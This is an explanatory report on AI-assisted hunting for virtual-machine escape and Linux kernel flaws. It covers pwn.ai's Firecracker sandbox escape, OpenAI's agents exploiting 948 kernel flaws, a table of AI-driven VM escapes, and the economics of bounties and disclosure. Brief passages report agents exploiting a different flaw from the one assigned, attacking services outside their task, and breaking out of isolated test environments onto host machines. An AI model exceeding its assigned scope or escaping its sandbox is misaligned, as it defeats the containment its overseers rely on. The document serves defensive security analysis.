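Early coverage made the result on Vercel's service sound more complete. According to Cybernews, the bounty notice described an escape from a microVM to the EC2 host that would let an attacker read and change other customers' data and run code in their sandboxes. Vercel could reasonably have paid the full $50,000 without seeing all of this on a production server, because its rules reserved that sum for flaws that could expose or change another customer's data, and leaked host memory may contain such data.

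To take over a host, the researchers needed to write to its memory as well as read it. They used the leaked data to work out the kernel's memory layout, then made controlled changes 64 bytes at a time. Desde Linux's *PwnEscape*, a Spanish summary of pwn.ai's account, explains that the team at first withheld the exact method to give administrators time to install the fix.

The follow-up attack used both abilities against Firecracker 1.16.1. From inside a guest, the exploit took control of the Firecracker process and made it run a function the researchers had chosen, with root privileges on the host. The function only printed proof that it had run. Firecracker kept working afterwards, and the researchers could still log in to the guest. Such an attack is more worrying for a cloud provider than one that crashes the server, because the provider may not notice it.

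However, the researchers had started Firecracker directly as root and without its "jailer", which is not how production systems are supposed to run it. The jailer is a companion program that confines the Firecracker process, and AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (2026) calls it a second line of defence. With the jailer in place, an attacker who controlled the process could have done far less. A different attack through the same flaw might still get past the jailer, because the kernel enforces the jailer's restrictions and the flaw allows changes to kernel memory. The researchers did not test this in the Firecracker demonstration.

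AWS said in a bulletin on 15 October that the flaw did not affect EC2 or its Lambda and Fargate services, which run customers' functions and containers. iTnews reported that customers of these services did not need to act. AWS's statement is consistent with the leak on Vercel's servers, which Vercel rents through EC2, because a customer who rents a whole physical server and runs Firecracker on it also supplies the host kernel and has to patch it.

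By the end of October, neither Cybernews nor Clubic had reported any confirmed malicious use of the flaw.

### The fix and the two severity scores

Linux's networking maintainers accepted a fix on 8 October, and it reached the main kernel on 14 October. If Yibelo reported the flaw before the contest closed, the fix took more than five weeks, compared with three days to find the flaw. Part of the delay came from discussions with the kernel's maintainers, and the flaw also affected products other than Vercel's. pwn.ai credits Vercel with doing its own investigation and warning other makers of hypervisors and sandboxes. Vercel had just paid the team giving this praise, but the warnings were clearly useful because the other vendors' customers faced the same risk.

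The fix checks at five places in the kernel's IPv4 code that the part of the packet covered by the checksum begins after the header, and drops the packet if it doesn't. Gerke reports that Michael S. Tsirkin, the developer responsible, describes the change as additional protection and plans a fuller check of the metadata when it arrives. Until that check is added, the kernel can still accept bad metadata and has to catch it later, so other code that relies on the metadata could contain similar mistakes. Developers also added the fix to older kernel series going back to 5.10, though some distributions were still preparing their own updates at the end of October.

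The Linux kernel's CVE team scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, or "critical". Red Hat, Amazon and the Linux distributor SUSE scored it 8.8, or "important". The three companies assumed that an attacker needs some privileges inside the guest, while the CVE team assumed that an attacker needs none.

The lower score seems more realistic. Cybernews suggests that ordinary network access is enough, but the guest's kernel normally writes the checksum metadata, so an ordinary program would first need additional privileges. This requirement hardly matters on a public cloud, where customers usually have root anyway. It matters more to a company that runs only its own software in its guests, because an intruder might have to take control of a guest before attacking the host.

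### What the model did and what the $700 covers

The team used GPT-5.6 Sol as the main reasoning engine in Omega-Pwn, its own experimental harness. The model let the team examine a large amount of code quickly. The researchers chose which lines of investigation to follow, checked the model's hypotheses and confirmed the results, according to Clubic. They therefore did more of the work than Artem Dinaburg did in the Trail of Bits test.

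Dinaburg had tested only the specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, so it was unclear whether the general-purpose Sol could help with an escape. PwnEscape shows that it can when skilled people direct it, but not whether Sol would have found the flaw alone or how much longer the team would have needed without it. In OpenAI's own test, Sol refused most advanced security requests, and the press accounts don't explain how the team dealt with this.

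pwn.ai put the cost of its API use, meaning the fees for sending text to the model and receiving its answers, at under $700. This excludes the researchers' pay, the lab machines and the work of building Omega-Pwn. Three days of an experienced researcher's time would probably cost more than the model did. It is also unclear how much of the project the figure covers. Clubic gives it as the cost of finding the flaw and iTnews as the cost of the research, which might include some of the work on the exploits.

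Even a complete account of pwn.ai's spending would cover only a successful search. The average cost of finding such a flaw must also include any spending by entrants who found nothing. The difference can be large. In Anthropic's search of OpenBSD, the run that found the most serious flaw accounted for a tiny fraction of the total cost. The $700 is good evidence that model fees need not be a barrier to this kind of research, but it is not a reliable estimate of the cost of finding the next escape.

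A second researcher, Adel Ka, who leads detection and response at the AI company Perplexity, reported an even quicker search, rediscovering the flaw less than two hours after seeing a screenshot of the bounty notice. Ka's AI assistant needed only a one-word hint, "VirtIO". But Yibelo pointed out that the flaw became much easier to find once developers had begun discussing it on public mailing lists, so the assistant may have benefited from other people's work, as with Calif's QEMU escape.

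The screenshot showed that someone had escaped from a microVM to its host, and Vercel had already named Firecracker in its description of the sandbox. Together, these details left a fairly small amount of code to search. Rauch announced the discovery without technical details and before the flaw had a CVE number. Publicising a flaw this way was once fairly safe, but it becomes riskier if a model can search the remaining possibilities in an afternoon.

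### The dispute over the reward

Yibelo received $50,000, the most the contest allowed for one report. When Vercel confirmed the discovery, several security specialists said this was far too little. Cybernews reported that one engineer claimed such a flaw would fetch $1 million on the underground market, and another commenter called the payment "daylight robbery". By comparison, Google paid Hyunwoo Kim $250,000 for Januscape, but Google's programme rewards attacks on KVM, so it might not have accepted a flaw in the host's networking code.

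Yibelo earned $50,000, the maximum Vercel had published in advance, for a flaw in Linux hosts across the industry. In an earlier challenge, Vercel had paid the same amount for each new way around its own filter for blocking attacks on React2Shell, a flaw in a popular web framework. ginoah and Pedhapati write in *The Vercel React2Shell Challenge* that 116 researchers took part and found 20 valid techniques, for which Vercel paid more than $1 million in all.

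The reward was about 70 times the reported API bill, but that comparison, like the $700 figure, leaves out the team's labour and the risk of finding nothing. A stronger argument for a larger reward is that many companies benefited from the discovery and only Vercel paid for it. Vercel had reason to pay for protecting its own customers, but not for the fix's value to every other cloud provider.

Ubl agreed that the reward was low and suggested a fund for flaws that affect everyone, including the largest cloud companies and the AI labs. Yibelo, who would gain from larger rewards, welcomed the idea and said that under the present system many talented hackers do not bother to report what they find. A researcher who reports an escape to a single company gives up a great deal of money if the underground price is anywhere near $1 million, though that figure is only one commenter's claim.

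## OpenAI's automated search of the Linux kernel

The pwn.ai researchers steered their model through one investigation and found one flaw. In mid-October 2026, OpenAI's security researchers automated most of that work. Several groups of agents searched the latest Linux kernel and wrote working exploits for 948 distinct flaws, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). Each exploit gives an ordinary user full control of the operating system, but none is a VM escape.

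OpenAI published the results on 4 November in a post that Mynavi News' *OpenAI、新型サイバーAI「GPT-6 Cyber」公開 Linuxの脆弱性1724件を発見* (2026) identifies as *A thousand fewer paths to root*. The post referred only to an "upcoming cyber model", and TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* complained that the post read like "guerilla marketing". ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers a day later and said it had used the model for the research. GPT-6 Cyber succeeded GPT-5.6-Cyber, which Trail of Bits had tested.

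### What kernel flaws have to do with virtual machines

KVM hosts and many of their guests run Linux, so a local privilege escalation can help an attacker in the guest or on the host.

An escape often requires root access in the guest. All three of Kim's KVM escapes require it, as does the attack on Firecracker's PCI transport. An attacker usually has to run code in the guest's kernel to send malformed requests to a virtual device, and Linux doesn't let ordinary accounts load code there. According to *The Linux Kernel threat model* in the kernel's documentation, the restriction applies even to users with administrator-like powers within a "user namespace", a kind of private compartment. So an intruder who breaks into a web server in a guest, or an agent given only an ordinary account, might need a local privilege escalation before attempting an escape. Cloud customers already have root on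 the machines they rent, so the run makes less difference for them.

An attacker who has broken out of a virtual machine into a well-confined VMM process can use a local privilege escalation on the host to complete the escape. But OpenAI's agents attacked a stock desktop system from an ordinary account, which can make a wide range of system calls. A VMM behind a system call filter can reach much less of the kernel, so many of the 948 flaws would probably be useless to an attacker confined to that process.

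The flaws do not by themselves let a guest affect its host. OpenAI's agents, for example, developed their exploits inside isolated virtual machines. An agent that gained root controlled only its guest, and would still have needed a flaw in the VMM or the host kernel to escape.

A single flaw can be of both kinds, as Januscape was on some Linux distributions. A search like OpenAI's could therefore find an escape flaw, though press reports of the run don't mention any in KVM.

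OpenAI did report that, in separate tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined flaws to break out of isolated virtual environments and run code on the host computers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). OpenAI then patched software, tightened network restrictions and reported the problems to the affected developers. The article doesn't identify the hypervisor or the flaws, so these tests add less to the public evidence than the Trail of Bits account, which lists each flaw and whether a fix existed.

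### From 40 million lines to 948 flaws

The kernel has more than 40 million lines of code, and much of it is of little use to an attacker with an ordinary account. Agents called Scouts searched its directories and files for security-relevant code that such an account could reach. They chose 5,034 targets containing about 2.8 million lines, or 7% of the kernel, according to Spider's Web's *AI zrobiła audyt Linuksa. Znalazła 948 dziur* (2026). Analyst agents then read this code and, within 12 hours, produced 2,308 candidate flaws after removing duplicates.

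The next agents tried to trigger each candidate in a virtual machine whose kernel had KASAN, which detects forbidden memory accesses. Each agent wrote a test program, watched its output and the system console, and revised the program until the flaw appeared or the agent used up its allowance. The agents reproduced 1,724 of the flaws in 30 hours.

Of these, 1,238 looked usable for privilege escalation and 313 for leaking information. Agents tried to write exploits for both groups with a Linux distribution's standard protections switched on, including randomised memory addresses and two processor features that restrict how the kernel can use an ordinary program's memory. The agents produced 1,169 working privilege escalation exploits, which the researchers traced to 948 distinct flaws.

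The table gives the yield and API cost of each stage. The final column is the stage's cost divided by the number of results from that stage alone.

| Stage | Results | Yield | Cost | Cost per result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting code | 5,034 targets | About 7% of the kernel's lines | $3,426 | $0.68 |
| Finding candidates | 2,308 candidates | 46 per 100 targets | $316,549 | $137 |
| Reproducing them | 1,724 flaws | 74.7% of candidates | $73,330 | $43 |
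| Exploiting for root | 1,169 exploits | 94.4% of 1,238 attempted | About $691,000 | $591 |
| Demonstrating leaks | 291 demonstrations | 93.0% of 313 attempted | About $85,000 | $292 |
| Grouping root exploits by cause | 948 flaws | 81.1% of exploits | Not listed | Not listed |

The whole run cost $1,213,430 in API credits, or about $1,280 for each of the 948 flaws. The stages in the table account for all but about $44,000, most of which was presumably spent on writing patches. The total excludes the researchers' pay and the cost of building the system.

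The agents raised few false alarms. They failed to reproduce 584 candidates, but OpenAI attributed only about 18 of these (3.1%) to faulty reasoning by the model, such as assuming a condition that could never occur. Others needed higher privileges or circumstances that were hard to recreate in the time allowed. Even if all 584 were wrong, three in four candidates would be real.

Duplicates were harder to remove. The analysts' list had already been deduplicated once, yet about a fifth of the finished exploits shared a cause with another exploit. Two reports can describe different symptoms of the same mistake, and the connection may not be clear until someone works out the fix. The 1,724 reproduced flaws probably include duplicates too.

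Writing exploits took almost two thirds of the money. OpenAI's researchers said they had far too many candidates to review by hand, so finding them was not the main difficulty. They needed to know which were real and which to report first. But the exploit stage eliminated few candidates. The agents exploited 94% of the flaws that looked suitable for privilege escalation, so the earlier sorting had already identified most of the exploitable ones.

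A defender who only wants to fix flaws might therefore stop after reproducing them. OpenAI had spent $393,305 by that stage, or about $228 per reproduced flaw. A working exploit can help persuade a busy maintainer that a flaw is urgent, but it may not always be worth several hundred dollars.

### Exploits that used the wrong flaw

In an earlier run, the agents reported 200 successful privilege escalations. Human reviewers found that in 20 of these, the agent had gained root through a different zero-day from the one assigned to it. A test that checked only for root access would have passed all 200.

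A 10% error of this kind matters because the assigned flaw gets a severe rating with no evidence that anyone can exploit it, and patching that flaw won't stop the exploit. If several agents exploit the same easy flaw, the total also counts it many times. The kernel contains so many exploitable flaws that an agent working on one can apparently come across another.

OpenAI responded by tightening the task rules and adding an independent check that each exploit used the assigned flaw. The press reports don't describe how this check works. It could involve patching only the assigned flaw and running the exploit again, since an exploit that still succeeds must be using a different flaw. OpenAI's researchers also review every exploit, patch and severity rating before sending a report to the kernel's maintainers.

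GPT-6 Cyber may also be less likely to stray from its task. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* describes an OpenAI test that tempted models to attack a service outside their assignment. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. However, an agent that avoids attacking a separate service might still use the wrong flaw in the kernel it was assigned.

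### Earlier models and a hardened kernel

OpenAI had made a similar run in July with GPT-5.6 Sol, the general-purpose model that pwn.ai later used. That run produced 166 privilege escalation exploits for $513,690, according to ENTER.CO's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language report. This is about $3,090 per exploit, and the cost per exploit fell by nearly 60% over the next three months. GPT-6 Cyber exploited 5.7 times as many flaws, but OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much on its run. An older specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, had produced 24 exploits.

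OpenAI's researchers examined a sample of 166 exploits and found at least ten techniques that neither they nor outside experts on kernel exploitation recognised. Five were "data-only" techniques, which change data the kernel relies on without making it run the attacker's code. The sample is the same size as the July total, so it may consist of the exploits from that run. If so, Sol devised these techniques, and they did not require the specialised model.

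The researchers also tried the system on an adapted version of Google's kernelCTF, whose kernel is hardened and exposes less code than a desktop system. In 112 hours, at a cost of $32,936, the agents produced 21 privilege escalation exploits and 25 demonstrations of information leaks. By the time OpenAI wrote its post, kernelCTF had accepted a total of 26 zero-day privilege escalation exploits from all entrants in 2026.

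Hardening doesn't explain the whole difference between 21 exploits and 948, because OpenAI spent less than 3% as much on the hardened kernel. Each exploit cost about $1,570, only 23% more than in the main run, which suggests that hardening made exploits somewhat more expensive but still feasible. It is unclear whether a larger budget would have produced many more, or whether the agents had already found most of the exploits possible in the smaller kernel.

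OpenAI estimated that the 21 exploits would earn about $1.5 million if Google's kernelCTF programme accepted them. It also valued the 948 exploits from the main run at between $18.9 million and $66.3 million, based on past contest payments of $20,000 and $70,000 for a single exploit. The kernelCTF estimate is more useful because 21 is close to the number of exploits the programme has accepted. No contest would pay its usual price for all 948 exploits, and prices would presumably fall if exploits became this easy to produce.

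### Patches after ten days

The system also wrote a patch for each flaw. According to TechRadar, OpenAI gave the model the surrounding source code and told it to run static checks, follow the conventions of nearby code and look for variants of the flaw that the patch might miss. Some of its first patches blocked the test program but changed more code than necessary or risked slowing the kernel down, Spider's Web reports.

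The scan and the manual analysis together took ten days. By the end, the 948 privilege escalation flaws had the following status:

| Status | Flaws | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Patched in the main kernel | 61 | 6.4% |
| Patch in staging | 43 | 4.5% |
| Under public report and discussion | 299 | 31.5% |
| None of these | 545 | 57.5% |

The shares assume that no flaw appears in more than one row. Even counting staged patches as well as finished ones, only 11% of the flaws had a patch on its way to users.

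These figures don't measure how quickly maintainers respond to OpenAI, because other people had found some of the same flaws. International Business Times Australia reports that 588 of the 948 were previously unknown. Subtracting the 61 patched flaws and the 299 under discussion from 948 also gives 588, so OpenAI apparently counted those 360 as already known. If so, other people had also found more than a third of the flaws its agents exploited.

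Overlap on this scale supports a rule that the kernel's developers had adopted in May. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, said then that AI-detected bugs were "pretty much by definition not secret", because researchers with the same tools kept sending duplicate reports to a private mailing list. The rule, now in the kernel's documentation, is to treat such flaws as public and report them directly to the relevant maintainers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. This saves work, but it also lets attackers read about a flaw before anyone has fixed it.

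OpenAI advised users to treat an ordinary account on a system without the latest patches as "functionally equivalent to root access" for a well-resourced attacker. It also recommended more layers of isolation, such as Firecracker or gVisor, which puts its own small kernel between a container and the host. For an agent kept in a virtual machine, this advice implies that an ordinary guest account is a weak barrier and that the hypervisor has to withstand an attacker with root. PwnEscape showed that the host needs prompt patches as well.

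By early November, OpenAI had sent maintainers 304 critical findings with proposed patches. It started with the most serious flaws, as the kernel community had suggested, and is sending the rest through Patch the Planet. The developers receiving these reports already had too much to review; one networking maintainer had described the team as "completely overwhelmed" in Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release*.

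Torvalds sounded more hopeful in a weekly update on 8 November, four days after OpenAI's post. Fixes were arriving faster than new reports, Torvalds wrote, "and that sounds lovely if true". As quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel*, the remark is about AI-related fixes in general, not OpenAI's run specifically. OpenAI still had hundreds of findings to send.

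## How quickly escape flaws are now found

Attempts to escape a virtual machine with a language model's help are much rarer than kernel exploits like OpenAI's, and the published results measure different things.

*Watching GLM 5.2 Escape QEMU* (Provos, 2026) describes an escape by GLM 5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. The target was QEMU's EDU device, a teaching example that no production build includes. The device detected guest requests for memory outside its buffer, but only logged them and then carried them out. Another team, Xchg Labs, had already published a complete escape through the same flaw. Provos set the task and gave approvals, while GLM 5.2 filled all eleven agent roles in the harness. The model built and tested two attacks that failed, changed its approach in round eight and ran code on the host by round thirteen.

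The table compares this case with the earlier ones. It leaves out Hyunwoo Kim's three KVM escapes because nobody has said whether AI helped find them.

| Target and tester | Model | Time | Reported cost | Human role | New flaw? | How far the attack got |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirtualBox (Cyera) | Claude Opus 4.1, at least at first | Unknown | Unknown | Designed prompts, tested leads | No | Crash, with signs of a write to host memory |
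| VMM in a memory-safe language (Anthropic) | Claude Mythos Preview | Unknown | Unknown | Probably none between prompt and report | Yes | Out-of-bounds write, no exploit |
| QEMU inside UTM (Calif) | Claude, version unknown | Unknown | Unknown | About a dozen short prompts | No | Code in the QEMU process |
| QEMU's EDU device (Provos) | GLM 5.2 | 13 rounds, hours unknown | Unknown | Set the task, gave approvals | No | Code in the QEMU process |
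| QEMU/KVM, Januscape (Trail of Bits) | GPT-5.6-Cyber | About 1 hour | Unknown | Set the task, restarted the host | No | Host crash |
| QEMU/KVM, libslirp (Trail of Bits) | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Unknown | Unknown | Updated the host | No | Escape |
| QEMU/KVM, newest QEMU (Trail of Bits) | GPT-5.6-Cyber | About 12 hours | Unknown | Updated and restarted the host | Three of four | Escape |
| Firecracker (Trail of Bits) | GPT-5.6-Cyber | Unknown | Unknown | Set the task | No | Host freeze |
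| Vercel Sandbox (pwn.ai) | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3 days to find the flaw | Under $700 in API fees | Chose what to investigate, checked results | Yes | Memory leak in production, root on a lab host without the jailer |

Only one row gives a cost, and only three give a time in hours or days. The 12-hour run is the only completed escape with a known duration. Felix Wilhelm's KVM escape took one person about two months in 2021. The agent looks very fast by comparison, but it had advantages that an attacker inside a guest would lack.

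### Three different speeds

People who say that AI now "finds escapes in hours" may mean that it finds an unknown flaw, builds an exploit for a known one, or uses a published fix to develop an attack.

Only pwn.ai's figure of three days measures the time to find escape flaws separately from the time to exploit them, and skilled researchers directed that search. The 12-hour run included both finding and exploiting. OpenAI's agents also took 12 hours to list their candidate kernel flaws, but many agents worked in parallel, so the elapsed time mostly reflects how much computing power OpenAI used.

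There is more evidence about building exploits, though most of it comes from outside virtual machines. OpenAI's agents exploited 94% of the kernel flaws that looked suitable for privilege escalation. A researcher at the security company Searchlight Cyber used GPT-5.6 Sol to turn a flaw in the website software WordPress, which only allowed reading from its database, into full control of the server. The model took about four hours, and the researcher needed much longer to understand how the exploit worked. The whole project used about $25 of a monthly subscription.

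Making exploits easier to develop also changes which flaws matter. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* describes a Linux flaw that let an attacker write only 16 bytes. Human reviewers would probably have considered it too weak to pursue, but an automated system from the security company XBOW used it to gain root access. As with the libslirp flaw whose fix Debian postponed, a severity rating can depend on how much effort the reviewer expects an attacker to make.

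*Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* gives the clearest timing for turning a bug fix into an exploit. Irregular, a firm that tests models for dangerous abilities, asked Sol to run code outside a sandboxed runtime, which confines a program without giving it a virtual machine. In the runtime's public source code, Sol found a bug fix that the developers had merged 55 minutes before the test began. It identified a possible security flaw remaining in the installed version and completed an exploit five hours after the merge. The developers released a version with the fix four days later, so even a user who installed every release immediately would have been exposed for most of that time.

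Chrome, a harder target, took longer. In Hacktron's *Watching GPT-5.6 Write a Chrome Exploit*, a tester asked three models to study security fixes in Chrome's JavaScript engine and attack a recent version of the browser. Sol Ultra, a setting of GPT-5.6 that delegates heavily to other agents, produced a working exploit within three days with only limited nudges. It used 74 sub-agents and condensed its notes 33 times. The tester stopped Grok 4.5 and a cheaper setting of Sol after both got stuck. Three months earlier, the same tester had built a Chrome exploit with Claude Opus 4.6. According to PentesterLab (2026), a security training site, that attempt took a week, $2,283 in API costs and 20 hours of human work.

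Of the three speeds, the speed of adapting fixes has the strongest evidence, because the start time is recorded, outsiders can look up the fix, and unrelated testers got results within hours or days. The evidence is thinner for virtual machines. Trail of Bits' agent used published libslirp fixes to escape, but nobody reported how long that took, and its one-hour Januscape attempt ended in a crash. An escape based on a well-labelled fix could plausibly take a few hours, but that is not yet a measured average.

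### The missing failures

Irregular is unusual in reporting failures as well as successes. Its FrontierCyber benchmark uses current software and devices with their normal defences and no planted flaws, and Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges, or just under 10%. Irregular's case studies, which include new flaws in a popular database and several phone models, would not on their own have shown that Sol failed the other 178 challenges.

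Nobody has published a comparable figure for VM escapes. Vercel reported that its technology chief's open-weight model failed to escape, but Vercel was advertising the strength of its sandbox, so it had a reason to report the failure. The number of contest entrants who searched the sandbox and found nothing is unknown. A security company that spends a week on a hypervisor and finds nothing has little reason to write about it.

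The targets also vary too much in difficulty for an average to mean anything. The EDU device exists to teach beginners how QEMU works, while Vercel's service ran on production servers, so recording both as "escaped" hides a large difference.

Most of the testers also benefit from impressive results. Trail of Bits and Irregular worked with OpenAI, and Calif, pwn.ai, Hacktron and XBOW promote their own skills or products. Readers can often check their claims, because maintainers confirm the flaws and issue fixes, but it is harder to check how the testers chose what to publish.

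Some selection works in the opposite direction, because criminals and intelligence agencies don't announce their escapes and OpenAI gave few details of the ones its agents achieved in testing. The published cases are therefore good evidence of what models can do, but not of how long a typical search takes.

### Measured growth in cyber capability

A fixed set of tasks avoids some of these problems, because every model attempts the same tasks and failures count towards the result. The AI Security Institute (AISI) uses such a set to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, could complete 16-minute tasks 80% of the time.

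AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports that the horizon was growing faster than the institute had thought. In November 2025, AISI estimated that it doubled every 8 months, or grew nearly threefold in a year. By February 2026, the estimate was a doubling every 4.7 months, or almost sixfold growth in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. Results from METR, a non-profit that makes similar estimates for software engineering, imply a doubling every 4.2 months.

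The test is now almost too easy to measure the newest models. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), which keeps results comparable across models but understates what they can do with more. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a time horizon.

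These tasks involve skills such as reverse engineering and attacking web applications, so a doubling of the horizon doesn't mean that models will find escapes twice as fast. Other measures changed at different rates. Irregular found GPT-5.6 Sol only slightly stronger than GPT-5.5, with a similar or slightly higher cost per success. But OpenAI's kernel search produced several times as many exploits in October as in July, on a larger budget.

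Weaker models have improved as well. The security firm Forescout tested 50 commercial, open-source and underground models, Infosecurity Magazine reported. In 2026 every model passed the basic vulnerability research tasks and half could write a working exploit by themselves. A year earlier, 55% of models had failed the research tasks and 93% had failed to develop an exploit. Forescout also found four new flaws in OpenNDS, a program that manages logins to public Wi-Fi, including one in code its own staff had already reviewed by hand.

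### AI costs and bounty prices

PwnEscape earned about 70 times its reported API bill in rewards, and OpenAI estimates that its own exploits for Google's hardened kernel would be worth about 45 times what they cost.

Entrants can't count on earning these extraordinary margins, because a working exploit doesn't guarantee a win. *When AI Makes 0-Days Feel Like N-Days*, a post from the security company STAR Labs, describes how an intern used AI to find a Linux kernel flaw and build a privilege escalation exploit for TyphoonPwn, a hacking contest in May 2026. The exploit worked in all ten trial runs. But the contest paid only the first three successful entrants, and the intern was drawn to go eighth of eleven. Three others won before the intern's turn. It then emerged that somebody else had reported the flaw two days before the contest.

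Bounty payments depend on flaws being scarce, and cheap searches make them less scarce. If many people can find the same flaw for a few hundred dollars, most will report it too late to earn anything, and organisers will probably lower their payouts or tighten their rules. Rewards for full VM escapes may stay high for longer than those for kernel exploits, because escapes are still rare. Attackers who want to use a flaw don't need to find it first, so the low cost of searching matters more to them than the falling odds of a prize.

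### Whether defenders can use up the supply

Suppose the code that separates guests from a host contains N flaws that would help an escape. Defenders find a share d of them and fix a share r of those they find. Attackers search independently and find a share a. A flaw is usable only if attackers have found it and defenders haven't fixed it, so attackers hold N × a × (1 − d × r) usable flaws.

If N = 100 and a = 0.2, attackers find 20 flaws. If defenders find 60% of all flaws and fix every one (d = 0.6, r = 1), attackers keep 20 × 0.4 = 8. If defenders fix only half of what they find (r = 0.5), attackers keep 20 × 0.7 = 14. These numbers are only illustrative. Because d and r appear in the formula only as a product, a team that finds 60 flaws and fixes 30 is no better protected than one that finds 30 and fixes them all.

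The assumption that attackers and defenders search independently is doubtful when they use similar models. Two people who run the same harness will probably get similar rankings of the source files and start with the same files. In that case, the share of the attackers' flaws that defenders also find replaces d. The table gives the number of usable flaws under several assumptions, starting from the same 100.

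| Assumption | All found flaws fixed | Half fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent searches | 8 | 14 |
| Similar searches: defenders find 90% of the attackers' flaws | 2 | 11 |
| Different searches: defenders find 30% of the attackers' flaws | 14 | 17 |
| Independent searches, but attackers can exploit every published fix that hosts lack | 8 | 38 |

Defenders benefit greatly when attackers use models similar to theirs, provided the fixes arrive. Attackers with an unusual model or method would still be able to exploit more of the flaws they find, which is one reason for defenders to search with several different models.

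The last row is the most worrying. Defenders find 60 flaws and publish fixes for all of them, but only 30 of the fixes are installed on hosts. Attackers can read the other 30 fixes and build exploits from them. They also hold 8 of the 40 flaws that defenders never found, for a total of 38. If defenders had not searched, attackers would have held 20. In this example, searching leaves defenders better off only if more than 80% of their fixes are installed. The row overstates the danger because no attacker can exploit every fix, but Irregular's five-hour exploit brings attackers closer to doing so.

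New code also adds flaws. Suppose there are 100 flaws to start with, developers add 30 a year, and defenders search once a year, finding 60% of the flaws present. If defenders fix everything they find, the total falls and levels off at 50. If they fix only half of what they find, they remove 30 a year, as many as developers add, and the total stays at 100. AI now writes a growing share of new code, which may have more or fewer flaws than code written by people.

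The real N is unknown. In a separate warning quoted by Cybernews, the security company Depthfirst counted 5,976 Linux kernel vulnerabilities published since the start of 2026. The kernel's developers give CVE numbers to many ordinary bugs, so only a fraction of these would help an attacker, and fewer still would help a guest escape. In August, Trail of Bits' agent found another new flaw in KVM's shadow MMU, which had already received three fixes that year. Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw in the curl library after earlier AI scans, which suggests that a small, stable program may run low on flaws long before an operating system kernel does.

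### How often two people find the same flaw

The American research institute RAND tried to measure this overlap in 2017, long before language models could search code, by studying a private collection of zero-day exploits. It calculated a collision rate, which Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines as the percentage of vulnerabilities that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* puts the rate at under 1% in 90 days, 5.7% in a year and 40% over the 14 years of data. Exploits survived for 6.9 years on average.

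RAND's rate is close to the right input for the model, because it measures how often public researchers find a flaw that somebody is secretly keeping. At 5.7% a year, public searching would reduce the attackers' 20 flaws only to about 19 in one year, even if every fix reached every machine. At that rate, a spy agency could keep its exploits for years with little risk that anyone else would find the same flaws.

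Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got higher figures from a different source, public records of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities. They counted those that two separate parties had reported. The rate was 12.7% overall and ranged from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. An earlier study of Microsoft bulletins had found a rate of just under 8%. They had to revise their first version because some apparent duplicates in Chrome's database came from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting twice.

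The two 2017 studies looked at different kinds of flaws, so their results don't really contradict each other. RAND got its flaws from specialists who wanted them to stay secret and may have chosen ones that were hard to find. Herr and colleagues counted flaws that people had chosen to report, often in heavily searched products. More than 60% of the repeat discoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report, perhaps partly because nobody gets credit for reporting a flaw after its fix is out.

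Both studies miss overlap between flaws that stay secret. Jason Healey of Columbia University pointed out to The Intercept (2017) that RAND counted only flaws that became public. Two governments, or a government and a criminal group, could hold the same flaw without the overlap appearing in the data.

The rates are probably higher now. Other people had apparently found about 38% of the 948 kernel flaws that OpenAI's agents exploited. If OpenAI had been an attacker and the others had fixed everything they found, that overlap would reduce 20 usable flaws to about 12. One search of one program can't establish a general rate, and many of the 948 flaws may have been easy to find. Still, 38% is several times the one-year rate that RAND found, and it fits Linus Torvalds' complaint about duplicate reports. The STAR Labs intern wasn't surprised by the duplicate, since AI had found the flaw "without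 much extra context".

### Rescorla's argument against searching

The low rates matter because of an old argument that searching for flaws may do more harm than good. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla considered a well-meaning researcher who finds a flaw that nobody else knows about. If the researcher reports it and the maintainers publish a fix, attackers learn of the flaw and break into machines that have not installed the fix. Had the researcher stayed silent, the flaw would have done harm only if an attacker had found it too.

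Call the cost of attacks after publication C_pub, the cost of secret attacks before publication C_priv, and the chance of rediscovery p. Reporting the flaw reduces the expected cost only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If secret and public attacks would do equal damage, p has to be above 50%. Rescorla expected secret attacks to do less damage because fewer people know how to carry them out, which would require a higher p. Of the 2017 rates, only RAND's 40% over 14 years comes near that threshold.

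Reporting flaws could still be worthwhile if it steadily reduced the number left to find. Rescorla tested this on a public database of vulnerabilities from 1997 to 2002 and found little evidence of such depletion. Even an analysis biased towards depletion produced a half-life for flaws of about 2.5 years, and the data were also consistent with no depletion.

The argument depends on flaws being found more or less at random. Simon (2004), in a mailing-list discussion of the paper, objected that people tend to find the same bugs. Rescorla (2004) answered that experts thinking alike doesn't mean they will find the same bugs. The paper's reason is that different researchers examine different parts of a program. That was a fair reply when a person could read only a small part of a large program, but it is weaker now that an automated search can cover the whole kernel in a day. The overlap in OpenAI's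 results also supports Simon's objection.

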